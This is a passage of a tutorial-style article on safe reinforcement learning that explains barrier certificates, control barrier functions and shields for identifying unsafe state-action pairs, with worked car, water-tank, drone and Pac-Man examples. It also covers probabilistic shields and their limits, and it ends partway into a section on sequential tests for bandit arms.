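# Barrier certificates and safety shields for identifying unsafe state-action pairs in reinforcement learning

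## What makes a state-action pair unsafe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, takes an action, and receives a number, the reward, that measures how good the result was. Over many attempts, it learns to act in ways that earn a lot of reward. This method has produced champion Go programs and controllers for robots and drones. But the agent makes mistakes as it learns, and some, such as flying a drone into a building, are too harmful to make even once.

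One remedy is a separate component that checks each action beforehand and blocks those that could end in failure. Researchers in formal verification, the field that proves programs correct, call this component a shield. Control engineers call it a safety filter and often build it around a barrier function, a formula that measures how far the system is from failure. The component has to identify which actions are unsafe in which situations, which is hard mainly because an action can make failure certain well before it happens.

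### States, actions and failures

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that earlier history doesn't affect these probabilities. A policy gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of future rewards, where later rewards usually count for a little less.

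To define safety, the designer must also specify a failure set, the states that the agent must never enter.

For example, a car driving towards a wall has the state (d, v), where d is the number of free cells in front of the car and v is its speed. An action changes the speed by −1, 0 or +1, which gives a new speed v' (never below 0). The car then moves v' cells, so the next state is (d − v', v'). It crashes if d − v' is negative, so the failure set is every state with d < 0.

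The reward could be anything here, such as a bonus for speed. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) proves that a learner can work out which policies are safe without looking at the rewards. A common alternative is to attach a cost to bad events and cap the expected total. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) points out that such a cap is weaker than a requirement that holds at every step. For example, a policy that crashes in one run out of a hundred meets a cap of 0.01 crashes per run.

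### States with no way out

Suppose the car is in state (1, 3), with one free cell between it and the wall and a speed of 3. It has not crashed yet, but even the hardest braking only reduces its speed to 2, so it will move two cells and hit the wall. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (Luo and Ma, 2022) calls such a state irrecoverable, meaning that it is not itself a failure but every policy leads from it to failure. A state is viable if at least one policy starting there avoids failure forever.

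For the car, the best policy is to brake at every step, since anything else leaves it both faster and nearer the wall. From speed v it then moves v−1 cells, then v−2, and so on down to 0, which adds up to v(v−1)/2. So a state is viable exactly when d ≥ v(v−1)/2. The difference between the two sides,

h(d, v) = d − v(v−1)/2,

is the number of free cells left once the car has braked to a stop. At (1, 3) it is 1 − 3 = −2.

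An invariant set is a set of states that the system never leaves under a suitable policy. Many invariant sets avoid failure. The states in which the car is parked (v = 0, d ≥ 0) form one, because a parked car can stay parked. The viable states form the largest, since any state in a failure-free invariant set is viable by definition. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines an action as safe in a given state if every possible next state lies in this largest set. A state-action pair, meaning a state together with an action the agent could take there, is unsafe if any possible next state lies outside the set.

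*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) calls an unsafe state-action pair critical if its state is viable. A shield is useful only at critical pairs, because in an irrecoverable state every action is unsafe and the shield has no safe alternative to choose.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes a delivery drone on a grid with a wind from the southwest. If the drone flies north from a cell near a building, it reaches the free cell to the north with probability p, but with probability 1 − p the wind carries it northeast into the building. Because the strict definition covers every possible outcome, flying north is unsafe however small 1 − p is.

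That can be too strict to be usable. An event with a small chance at every step will eventually happen, so for some systems no action is strictly safe. Könighofer and colleagues therefore also give a version with a threshold ε. An action is safe if, assuming the safest possible behaviour afterwards, the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps is at most ε. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines a state as viable if some policy avoids failure for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. It limits the horizon because its model allows random disturbances of any size.

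Under the threshold version, an agent can stay within the risk limit at every step and still exceed it over the whole run. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with action A, which carries no risk, and action B, which fails one time in ten. The limit is a 10% risk over four steps. At the first step the shield allows B, because the agent could take A from then on. If B succeeds, the shield no longer counts that risk at the second step, so it allows B again. An agent that takes B all four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. A shield could track past risks, but such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

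### The fatal action comes before the crash

Back on the road, where nothing is random, the test for a pair takes one line of algebra. An action that brings the speed to v' puts the car in state (d − v', v'). The value of h there is

d − v' − v'(v'−1)/2 = d − v'(v'+1)/2,

so the pair is safe exactly when d ≥ v'(v'+1)/2. With four free cells and speed 2, the three actions come out as follows.

| Change of speed | New speed v' | Next state | h in the next state | Pair |
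|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | (3, 1) | 3 | safe |
| 0 | 2 | (2, 2) | 1 | safe |
| +1 | 3 | (1, 3) | −2 | unsafe |

Accelerating would require six free cells, and the car has four. If it accelerates, it ends the step with one free cell left and crashes on the next step, even under full braking. Attributing the crash to the last action would wrongly blame the braking, which was the best choice still available.

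The delay between an unsafe action and the crash grows with speed. If an action brings the car to speed 10 with 54 free cells, one short of the 55 it needs to stop, full braking postpones the crash by nine steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point with a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before any sensor could detect a fall. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025), which put people in a realistic racing simulator, notes that inexperienced drivers often miss the braking point before a hairpin and then slide off the track.

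The formula also confirms that h separates safe states from unsafe ones exactly. Since v' is at least v − 1, no action can raise h, so a car with negative h never gets back to h ≥ 0. If such a car has not crashed yet, its speed is at least 2, so it moves at least one cell per step even while braking and eventually hits the wall.

### Proving safety with a barrier certificate

Few systems can be solved by hand like this, and for most, nobody can list the viable states. A barrier certificate proves safety without such a list. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan et al., 2019) traces the idea to the mathematician Nagumo in the 1940s. He showed that, under mild smoothness conditions, a system stays inside the region h ≥ 0 exactly when h is not decreasing anywhere on the region's edge. In the 2000s, control theorists developed barrier certificates to verify systems that mix continuous motion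 with sudden switches, apparently rediscovering Nagumo's result.

Luo and Ma use a version for systems that move in steps. Fix a policy. A function h of the state is a barrier certificate for that policy if it meets three conditions:

1. h(s) ≥ 0 for every state s in which the system can start.
2. h(s) < 0 for every failure state s.
3. If h(s) ≥ 0, then h(s') ≥ 0 for every state s' that can follow s under the policy.

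These conditions imply that the policy never fails, which we can prove by induction. Let s₀, s₁, s₂, … be the states of any run. By condition 1, h(s₀) ≥ 0. If h(sₜ) ≥ 0 at some step t, then h(sₜ₊₁) ≥ 0 by condition 3. So h is at least 0 at every step. By condition 2, every failure state has negative h, so the run never contains one.

The first two conditions are usually easy to satisfy, and nearly all the difficulty is in the third. It must hold at every state with h ≥ 0, including states that no run has visited, because a single exception breaks the induction. Checking a million sampled states therefore provides evidence for the third condition but does not prove it.

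A certificate shows that states with h ≥ 0 are safe under the policy, but it doesn't show that states with h < 0 are unsafe. For example, h could equal 0 when a car is parked short of the wall and −1 in every other state. If the policy never starts a parked car, this function meets all three conditions, yet it is negative for nearly every viable state.

The car's own h is a much better choice. It meets all three conditions for the policy of braking at every step from (4, 2). Condition 1 holds because h = 3 at the start. Condition 2 holds because v(v−1)/2 is never negative, so h < 0 whenever d < 0. Condition 3 holds because braking from speed v ≥ 1 gives v' = v − 1, and h in the next state is d − (v−1)v/2, the same as before. A parked car doesn't move, so its h doesn't change either. If the car instead holds its speed from (4, 2), the free distance goes from 4 to 2 to 0 to −2, and the car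 crashes. No certificate can exist for that policy from this start, because it would prove by induction that the car never crashes.

### From judging a policy to judging an action

A learning agent keeps changing its policy, so a certificate for one fixed policy goes out of date quickly. A control barrier function keeps the second condition but replaces the third with a weaker requirement that in every state with h ≥ 0, at least one action leads to a state with h ≥ 0. The agent can take any such action at each step, and if it starts with h ≥ 0, it stays safe by the same induction. The car's h qualifies, because braking is always available and never lowers it.

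In practice control engineers usually add a speed limit on the approach to danger. In the continuous-time definition that Ames and colleagues give, h may fall, but the rate at which it may fall shrinks to zero at the edge of the safe region. Oh and colleagues use the step-by-step form

h(s') ≥ (1 − α) h(s), with α between 0 (excluded) and 1.

At α = 1 this is just h(s') ≥ 0. A smaller α makes the system ease off earlier and avoids last-moment interventions.

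Both versions require s', the state that the candidate action would lead to. Finding it means running a model of the system at every decision, and often no good model exists. A state-action barrier function avoids this by scoring the pair directly. *State-action control barrier functions* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea. If q(s, a) ≥ 0 means safe, the definition requires a set of states, free of failures, in which every state has at least one action with q ≥ 0 and every such action leads back into the set. The paper proves that any control barrier function h yields such a function by setting q(s, a) = h(s'). For the car, this gives q = d − v'(v'+1)/2, which is the fourth column of the table.

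The 2023 work used q for speed, because q could be given a simple shape that made finding the nearest safe action an easy optimisation problem. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) instead learns q from recorded transitions, with no model of the dynamics. Errors in a model can therefore no longer add to errors in the barrier, but learning q introduces its own errors. The paper states that its most general method, which learns q by reinforcement learning, has no formal guarantee because nothing bounds the learning error.

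### Shields before and after the choice

Shields came out of formal verification in the 2010s. Bloem and colleagues proposed attaching a small corrective component to a finished system so that it could not break its safety rules while running. Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the idea to reinforcement learning, computing the shield in advance from a simplified, finite model of the environment by ruling out every state from which the environment could force a failure. Oh and colleagues see the finite model as the main difference between shields and safety filters, since safety filters work directly on the original states, which are often continuous. Both methods separate the safe actions from the unsafe ones in each state.

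Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put a shield. The first is before the agent chooses an action, where the shield gives it a list of allowed actions. At (4, 2) the list would be "brake" and "hold speed", and the agent could pick either. The learning algorithm must accept such a list, and Könighofer and colleagues note that several popular algorithms have versions that do.

A shield can also act after the agent chooses an action, letting the action through if it is safe and substituting another if it is not. This works even with a policy that has finished training, and the agent needs no information about the shield. There are several ways to choose the substitute. Alshiekh and colleagues have the agent rank several actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. Control engineers typically take the safe action closest to the original. Luo and Ma sample several actions from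 an exploration policy and switch to a backup policy that already has a certificate only if none of the sampled actions is safe.

These choices are equally safe but can feel very different. When the car is at (4, 2) and the requested action is to accelerate, the closest safe action is to hold speed, while a backup policy of full braking would slow the car down. In the 83-participant racing study, Oh and colleagues compared a filter that makes small, smooth corrections with a conventional one that intervenes at the last moment. Drivers reported more control and comfort with the smooth filter, which was at least as robust.

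A shield that replaces unsafe actions after the agent chooses them also complicates the learning signal. Suppose the agent chooses to accelerate, but the shield makes the car hold its speed. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either punishing the choice to accelerate or giving it the reward earned by holding speed. Neither method guarantees that the agent stops choosing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

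### Misses and false alarms

Oh and colleagues define a perfect filter as one that always outputs a safe action and leaves the agent's proposed action unchanged if it was already safe. Real shields fail to do one or the other, either accepting an unsafe pair (a miss) or refusing a safe one (a false alarm).

A shield for the car would miss an unsafe pair if it checked only one step ahead and allowed any action with d − v' ≥ 0. At (4, 2) it would allow acceleration, since the car would still have one free cell. At the next step the possible speeds are 2, 3 and 4, all too fast for one cell, so the shield would block every action, too late to prevent a crash. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a fallback, such as braking or landing, for states where no safe action remains, but from (1, 3) the fallback crashes too.

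The control barrier condition with α = 1/2 can produce a false alarm. At (4, 2), h is 3, so the next state needs h of at least 1.5. Holding speed gives h = 1, so the shield blocks it, although the table shows that the pair is safe. The car has to brake, so it stays safe but arrives later than necessary. An agent that learns behind this shield never observes the reward for holding speed at (4, 2). Engineers call a shield permissive if it blocks few safe actions, and this one is less permissive in exchange for a smoother ride.

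A shield can avoid one kind of error by committing the other. If it blocks every action except staying parked, it never misses an unsafe action, but it also blocks safe ones. A low crash count therefore means little without the number of safe actions blocked. It can also hide misses, because an unsafe action may do no damage when outcomes depend on chance. Castellano and colleagues therefore count exposure, the number of times a learner takes an unsafe action, whether or not harm follows.

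Both kinds of error depend on the risk threshold. Könighofer and colleagues trained a drone in a grid world where each cell's wind had a 5% chance of pushing it off course. With a tolerated risk of zero over the next 20 steps, the shield forced the drone to fly all the way around the buildings. With a tolerance of 3% or 5%, the shield allowed the shorter route between them, and the drone learned faster and earned more reward but collided more often during training. Blocking the shorter route, which is correct at a tolerance of zero, would therefore be a false alarm at 5%.

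## Computing a shield from a known model

If a model lists every state and every possible outcome of every action, a computer can find the unsafe pairs exactly, with no learning or sampling. The result is a mathematical proof, but only about the model. Alshiekh and colleagues set out the standard method in 2017. It turns a rule about what must never happen and a simplified description of the environment into a game that the shield must never lose.

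### Writing down what must not happen

The car's failure set was the set of states with d < 0. Many safety rules don't fit that form because they concern the order of events. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a controller that opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot water tank. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. Whether closing the valve now breaks the three-second rule depends on when it last opened, which the water level doesn't show.

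They write such rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". Half of the valve rule reads

G((open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed)).

In words, whenever the valve is open at one step and closed at the next, it stays closed for the two steps after that.

The method covers only safety rules, which are rules whose violations can always be detected after a finite number of steps, such as "the tank never overflows." It does not cover "the drone eventually reaches its destination," because no finite stretch of flight proves that the drone will never arrive.

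A standard algorithm translates a safety rule into an automaton, a machine with finitely many internal states that reads what happens at each step and moves to an error state once something breaks the rule. For the valve, the automaton mostly counts seconds since the last switch. If we add the automaton's state to the environment's state, the rule becomes an ordinary failure set again, containing every combined state in which the automaton is in an error state.

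### The abstraction

The simplified description of the environment is called an abstraction. For the tank, it tracks the water level and specifies which levels can follow each level. Each second, 1 to 2 litres flow in if the valve is open and none if it is closed, while 0 to 1 litre flows out either way. The abstraction leaves out the heater, whose energy use the agent is trying to minimise, because the heater is irrelevant to the rule. It lists what can happen without assigning probabilities.

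The abstraction must include everything the real environment can do, and it may include more. If the real inflow never exceeds 1.5 litres per second, which is below the model's maximum, the shield guards against overflows that can't occur, so it raises some false alarms but stays safe. If the pump can deliver 3 litres per second, which is above that maximum, the proof no longer applies to the real tank.

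### The safety game

Alshiekh and colleagues combine the automaton and the abstraction into a game between the agent and the environment. At each step, the environment picks any observation that the abstraction permits, and the agent picks an action. The agent loses if the automaton reaches its error state. Treating the environment as an opponent covers the worst case, so a shield that wins this game also wins when the environment is not adversarial. The game for the tank has 602 states.

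The states from which the agent can avoid losing forever form the winning region. We can find it by elimination:

1. Start with every state-action pair allowed.
2. Remove every pair that can fail at once.
3. Remove every pair that can lead to a state with no allowed action left.
4. Repeat step 3 until it removes nothing.

In the car example with a top speed of 4, the first round is the one-step check described earlier, which removes every pair with d < v'. It keeps acceleration at (4, 2), but that action leads to (1, 3), where the check removes every action.

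The second round removes every pair that leads to such a dead end. A state (d, v) with v ≥ 1 has no action left if even braking fails, which happens when d < v − 1. A pair leads to (d − v', v'), so the second round removes it if d − v' < v' − 1, that is, d < 2v' − 1. For v' = 3 this means fewer than five free cells, so the round removes accelerating at (4, 2).

The table shows how many free cells a pair needs in order to survive.

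| New speed v' | After round 1 | After round 2 | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 10 |

Each further round adds one step of braking to the requirement, until it reaches v' + (v' − 1) + … + 1 = v'(v' + 1)/2, the formula derived earlier by hand. With a top speed of 4, the fourth round is the last to remove anything. Stopping earlier would leave some unsafe state-action pairs in the allowed set. For example, accelerating at (5, 2) is still allowed after two rounds, but it takes the car to (2, 3), and even if the car then brakes to (0, 2), it hits the wall on the next step.

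The car has no opponent because nothing about it is uncertain. Könighofer and colleagues run the same computation for their delivery drone, with the wind as the opponent. In one cell, the wind can push the drone into a building whether it flies north or east, so the first round marks that cell as dangerous. They note that the computation takes time proportional to the size of the game graph.

### Why the result is safe and permissive

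When the elimination stops, every remaining pair leads only to states that are not failures and still have an allowed action. An agent that starts in such a state and takes only allowed actions therefore never fails, by the same induction as for a barrier certificate. The function that equals 0 on these states and −1 everywhere else is a control barrier function.

The elimination also never removes a safe pair. A pair removed in the first round can fail at once, and a pair removed in the second round can lead to a state where every action can fail at once. In general, if the agent takes a pair removed in round k, the environment can force a failure within k steps, whatever the agent does next. So the shield has no misses and no false alarms with respect to the model.

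The shield can still block actions that are safe in the real environment, because the abstraction usually permits behavior that never happens there. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that for every action the shield blocks, there is some environment, consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, in which the action has a nonzero probability of breaking the rule no matter what the agent does next. Their shield is therefore the most permissive one that is safe in every environment fitting the abstraction, and an engineer who knows more about the environment could build a more permissive one.

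The finished tank shield blocks the controller from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because opening it commits the controller to three seconds of inflow, or up to 6 litres. At low levels, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because up to 3 litres can drain during the three seconds that the valve must stay closed. Computing this shield took less than a second on a desktop computer, and shields for two small grid worlds and a simulated car took between 0.6 and 2 seconds.

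The shield's guarantee depends on the abstraction. The game counts a run as a win for the agent if the environment does something the abstraction rules out, because otherwise the agent could never win. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore prove only that the safety rule can't be broken until the environment has left the abstraction. The shield also needs correct information about the system's current state. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep a system out of every state marked "collision" but can't make a vision system recognise an obstacle.

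### Tolerating a small risk

A strict shield blocks every action when all of them carry some risk. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) therefore restore the probabilities to the model and compare each action's risk with that of the safest available action.

For each action a in a state, let val(a) be the lowest probability of failure that the agent can still achieve after taking a. A model checker, a program that calculates the probabilities of events in a model, can work this out for every pair. Let optval be the smallest of these values in the state. For a number δ between 0 and 1, the δ-shield allows a exactly when

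δ · val(a) ≤ optval.

At δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it allows every action. At δ = 0.5 it allows actions with up to twice the risk of the safest one, so if the safest action fails 1% of the time, actions that fail up to 2% of the time are allowed. The safest action always passes, so the agent always has at least one action available. A fixed risk limit could block every action in a state where all of them are dangerous.

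Jansen and colleagues tested the idea on the arcade game Pac-Man, estimating the probabilities of the ghosts' movements from observed play. A full model of one maze has about 10⁵⁰ states, mostly because each state includes which dots Pac-Man has eaten. The dots don't affect safety, and leaving them out reduces the model to about 10¹² states. That is still too many to analyse at once, so they looked only ten steps ahead and checked many pieces of about a million states each. The largest maze took about six hours on one processor core.

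Over 300 training games in a small maze with one ghost, the agent won 4% of games without the shield and 84% with it. With three ghosts in a larger maze, it won only 1% without the shield and 7% with it, and with four ghosts it won no games either way. Jansen and colleagues explain that with three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead isn't enough to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded. He can enter a dead end more than ten steps before he is caught, so the shield doesn't detect it, just as too few rounds of elimination leave some of the car's dead ends undetected.

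### Local judgements do not bound the total risk

The value val(a) assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible after a. Jansen and colleagues warn that a sequence of bad choices can still fail with high probability. They consider assuming the worst about later choices instead. This would give a real guarantee, but the shield may be too restrictive and can leave the agent with no action.

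Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show how serious the problem is. One of their examples amounts to a journey in three stages. At each of the first two stages, the agent can take a shortcut that fails 10% of the time or a detour that never fails. The third stage fails 10% of the time whatever the agent does. The total probability of failure is then

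- 10% with two detours,
- 1 − 0.9² = 19% with one shortcut,
- 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% with two shortcuts.

Suppose the tolerated total is 20%. The agent may then take either shortcut but not both. At each of the first two stages, val is 0.19 for the shortcut and 0.10 for the detour, so a δ-shield either allows both shortcuts or blocks both. If δ is at most 0.10/0.19, or about 0.53, it allows both, and the agent can exceed the limit. If δ is larger, it blocks both, even though taking one would be acceptable.

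A δ-shield can make an error even on a single action, because it compares the actions' risks with each other and not with the threshold for total risk. If the threshold is 20% and the safest action fails 20% of the time, a shield with δ = 0.5 still allows an action that fails 28% of the time. If the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every action with any risk, however small. Heck and colleagues prove that both kinds of error occur for every δ and every threshold strictly between 0 and 1.

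The earlier example of an agent that takes a 10% risk four times shows a similar weakness in Könighofer and colleagues' fixed limit for each action. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that probabilistic shields usually ignore past risk to keep the computation manageable.

In the three-stage journey, the second shortcut is safe if the agent took a detour at the first stage and unsafe if it took a shortcut there, even though the state and action are the same. With a risk limit on the whole run, the label of a state-action pair can therefore depend on the history. A classifier that receives only the state and the action can't reproduce such labels, however much data it has. Such a classifier works only with a tolerance of zero or a convention about what happens before and after the action, such as the assumption that the agent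 will behave as safely as possible from then on.

### No shield is both safe and maximally permissive

For the three-stage journey, a shield with memory would solve the problem if the agent doesn't randomise. It would block the second shortcut if the agent had taken the first. Heck and colleagues prove that memory isn't enough in general.

The counterexample starts with a fair coin flip that sends the agent to a left or right room. In each room the agent can take a careful action, which ends the run harmlessly, or a risky one, which always fails. The tolerated probability of failure is 0.5. There are four deterministic policies.

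| Left room | Right room | Probability of failure | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| careful | careful | 0 | yes |
| risky | careful | 0.5 | yes |
| careful | risky | 0.5 | yes |
| risky | risky | 1 | no |

Suppose some shield is both safe and maximally permissive. "Safe" means that every agent behind the shield fails with probability at most 0.5. "Maximally permissive" means that the shield never changes a choice of an agent whose policy is already within that limit. Now suppose the agent that is risky in both rooms is behind this shield, lands in the left room, and proposes the risky action.

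Suppose first that the shield blocks the action. The agent that is risky only on the left would have reached the same room by the same history and proposed the same action. A shield's response depends only on the history and the proposed action, so it blocks this agent too. But this agent's policy is within the limit, so the shield isn't maximally permissive.

Suppose instead that the shield allows the action. It must then block the risky action in the right room, since otherwise the agent fails with probability 1. But the agent that is risky only on the right reaches that room by the same history and proposes the same action, so the shield blocks it too. That agent's policy is also within the limit, so again the shield isn't maximally permissive. Both cases contradict the assumption, so no such shield exists.

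The shield in this proof can use the full history of the current run, but that history does not include what the agent would have done in the other room. The shield needs this information because the probability of failure depends on all possible runs.

Heck and colleagues extend the result to every threshold strictly between 0 and 1 by adding a step before the coin flip. For a threshold of 0.1, the run could fail at this step with probability 0.05, continue to the coin flip with probability 0.1, and otherwise end safely. If the agent fails with probability p after the coin flip, the total failure probability is 0.05 + 0.1p, which is at most 0.1 exactly when p ≤ 0.5. The rest of the proof is the same as before. At a threshold of 0, the two properties do not conflict, and the strict shield has both.

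### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

No shield can fully have both properties, so Heck and colleagues build several that each give up part of one. Two of these record the agent's choices as it acts, and they differ in what they assume about the runs that didn't happen.

The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have been as careful as possible everywhere else. Let V(s) be the lowest achievable probability of failure from state s, and Q(s, a) the lowest achievable probability after taking action a there. At each step k of the current run, the shield adds

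Pₖ · (Q(sₖ, aₖ) − V(sₖ)),

where Pₖ is the probability that the agent's choices and chance would lead to this point. The sum measures how much avoidable risk the agent has taken on. The shield lets the agent do as it likes as long as the sum stays within the budget, which is the threshold minus V at the start.

In the three-stage journey, the budget is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The first shortcut uses 0.19 − 0.10 = 0.09 of it. A second shortcut would use another 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, but only 0.01 is left, so the shield correctly blocks it. With the two rooms, the budget is 0.5 and a risky action in either room uses exactly 0.5. The shield therefore allows both, and an agent that takes the risky action in both rooms fails every time. The optimistic shield never interferes with an acceptable policy, but it guarantees only that the choices along any one run could have come from an acceptable policy.

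The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have taken the riskiest action everywhere else. It starts from the highest possible probability of failure and adds up how much each choice has lowered it. Once the total reduction brings the worst case under the threshold, the agent can choose freely. In the three-stage journey, the worst case is 0.271 and the threshold is 0.2, so the agent needs a reduction of 0.071. The shield always blocks the first shortcut, but the detour lowers the probability by 0.271 − 0.19 = 0.081, so the shield then allows the second. In the two-room example, it blocks the risky action in both rooms, even for an agent that would have taken it in only one. This shield keeps every agent within the limit but raises many false alarms.

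Other shields fall between these two. In the two-room example, a shield could allow the risky action on the left and always block it on the right. Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated, because it is safe but would become unsafe if it allowed anything more. A shield that allows the risky action only on the right is also saturated, and so is one that allows it with probability up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right. None of these is better than the others in absolute terms, so the designer has to decide which acceptable policies to give up.

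Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but their general proof relies on the axiom of choice and so doesn't provide a way to find one. In practice, they approach one step by step, starting with a strict shield and going through a log of choices an agent wanted to make, each with its history. They add a choice to the allowed list only if the worst agent the enlarged list permits still stays within the limit. The order matters because a useless choice added early can use up risk that a useful one would have needed later.

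The log can come from earlier runs in the offline version or grow as the agent runs in the online version. The online version blocks a new risky choice the first time and can allow it from the next run on. Updating the list during a run would be quicker but unsafe. In the two-room example, the agent would get permission for the risky choice in whichever room it landed in, so an agent that is risky in both rooms would always fail.

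### Experiments on small models

Heck and colleagues compared these shields on four models. The smallest, a corridor with slippery cells, has 15 states, and the largest, a drone delivery task, has about 87,000. For each model they used an agent that only pursues reward, one trained to be timid, and one that acts at random. They report the probability of failure and the share of the agent's choices that the shield let through. The table gives the results for the reward-seeking agent on two models: a power manager that must serve requests before its battery runs out, with a limit of 5%, and the large drone task, with a limit of 20%. The additive δ-shield is a variant that compares differences in risk instead of ratios.

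| Shield | Power manager: failures | Choices allowed | Large drone task: failures | Choices allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | all | 91.2% | all |
| Strict | 0% | 77.1% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Additive δ-shield | 47.9% | all | 13.9% | 91.5% |
| Optimistic | 16.1% | all | 58.6% | 96.7% |
| Pessimistic | 0% | 76.7% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Offline | 5.0% | 84.8% | 20.0% | 74.3% |
| Online | 4.7% | 83.9% | 19.7% | 73.3% |
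| Offline, without memory | 4.4% | 84.4% | 0% | 16.0% |

The offline and online shields came close to the limit without exceeding it, and both allowed more than the strict shield. The online shield did almost as well as the offline one and didn't require a log in advance. The pessimistic shield was nearly identical to the strict one on all four models. The original δ-shield, which the table omits, behaved exactly like the strict shield for every δ, because each model has a policy with zero risk and the ratio test then rejects any risk.

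The additive δ-shield was hard to predict. On the power manager, it blocked nothing at any of the three limits tested. On the large drone task with a limit of 20%, it happened to stay within the limit while allowing more than any shield with a guarantee. On the same task with a limit of 5%, it allowed only 16% of choices, compared with 25.6% for the offline shield. A designer could find a good setting by checking the finished agent against the model, but the shield itself doesn't guarantee one.

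Dropping the memory often made the offline shield much stricter, as on the large drone task, but in a few cases the shield allowed more choices without it. With the random agent on a smaller drone task and a limit of 20%, the shield allowed 81.2% of choices without memory and 72.2% with it. A random agent rarely repeats a long history, so a log of histories probably covers few of its later choices, whereas a permission tied only to the state applies every time the agent returns to that state.

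These failure rates are exact for the strict, δ- and offline shields, because a model checker calculated them. Those for the optimistic, pessimistic and online shields come from simulations of about three million steps each, so they have some statistical error. That error doesn't affect the guarantees for the pessimistic and online shields, which are proved. The offline shields used a log of one million steps, but in most cases 40,000 steps were enough to get close to the final share of allowed choices. The slowest shield handled about 700 queries per second, and none needed more than 500 megabytes of extra memory.

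### Software

Until recently, engineers had to write a formal model by hand and connect a verification program to the learning code to build a shield. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents tools for both tasks. TempestPy, a Python library, computes the risk of every state-action pair once, before training, and then attaches the shield to any environment that uses Gymnasium, a common programming interface for reinforcement learning. A companion package, MiniGridSafe, provides grid worlds with slippery floors and moving adversaries, and writes their formal models automatically. For other environments, engineers still have to supply the model.

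TempestPy can also treat other actors as opponents, which combines the safety game with probabilities. In one test, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling adversary. With a tolerance of zero, the shielded agent quickly learned to do this, while the unshielded one kept getting caught throughout training. For tolerances above zero, the library applies the threshold to each action separately and assumes the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards, so, by the argument of Heck and colleagues, the threshold doesn't limit the risk of a whole run.

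Model size is the main practical limit. TempestPy stores every state individually, which Pranger and Könighofer say restricts it to small state spaces. They plan to add methods that represent many states at once. The prototype by Heck and colleagues has handled 87,000 states. Könighofer and colleagues say the best shielding methods can handle billions of states, but they expect that real applications may need far more.

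## Finding every unsafe pair from observed failures

A model lets a computer find the unsafe pairs before the agent acts, but without one the agent can learn that an action is unsafe only by taking it and observing the result. Castellano and colleagues prove that in a finite environment, an agent learning this way finds every unsafe pair after a finite expected number of trials. The agent suffers some damage in the process, and the amount depends on properties of the environment that may be unknown.

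### Discarding an arm at its first damage

The proof builds on a simpler problem, the multi-armed bandit, which has actions but no states. A bandit is a row of slot machines, called arms, and the agent pulls one arm in each round. Castellano and colleagues ignore the payout and consider only damage. Each pull of arm a independently causes damage with an unknown probability μₐ.

If the designer tolerates no risk, every arm with μₐ > 0 is unsafe, and the agent discards an arm the first time it causes damage. A safe arm never causes damage, so the agent never discards one. An unsafe arm lasts 1/μₐ pulls on average, so an arm that causes damage 2% of the time lasts an average of 50 pulls. The expected exposure is at most the sum of these averages over all unsafe arms, however long the agent plays.

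In the usual bandit problem, where the agent looks for the arm with the highest average payout, the total loss from pulling inferior arms has no such limit. The loss keeps growing because the agent can never be quite sure which average is highest, whereas it needs only one damaging pull to know for certain that an arm is unsafe.

### A sequential test when some risk is acceptable

Suppose the designer tolerates a damage probability of up to μ = 0.1. One damaging pull then doesn't prove that an arm is unsafe, so the agent has to weigh each arm's whole record. Castellano and colleagues use a sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. It compares the damage probability μ with a lower one, μ − ε, where the designer chooses the slack ε. With ε = 0.05, the two probabilities are 10% and 5%.

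Each arm's score is the logarithm of how many times likelier its record is if 10% of pulls are damaging than if 5% are. The score starts at 0. A damaging pull adds ln(0.1/0.05) ≈ 0.693 and a harmless pull adds ln(0.9/0.95) ≈ −0.054, so it takes about 13 harmless pulls to cancel one damaging pull. The agent discards the arm once the score reaches ln(1/α), where α is the tolerance for false alarms. At α = 0.05 the threshold is about 3, which an arm starting from 0 reaches after five damaging pulls in a row.

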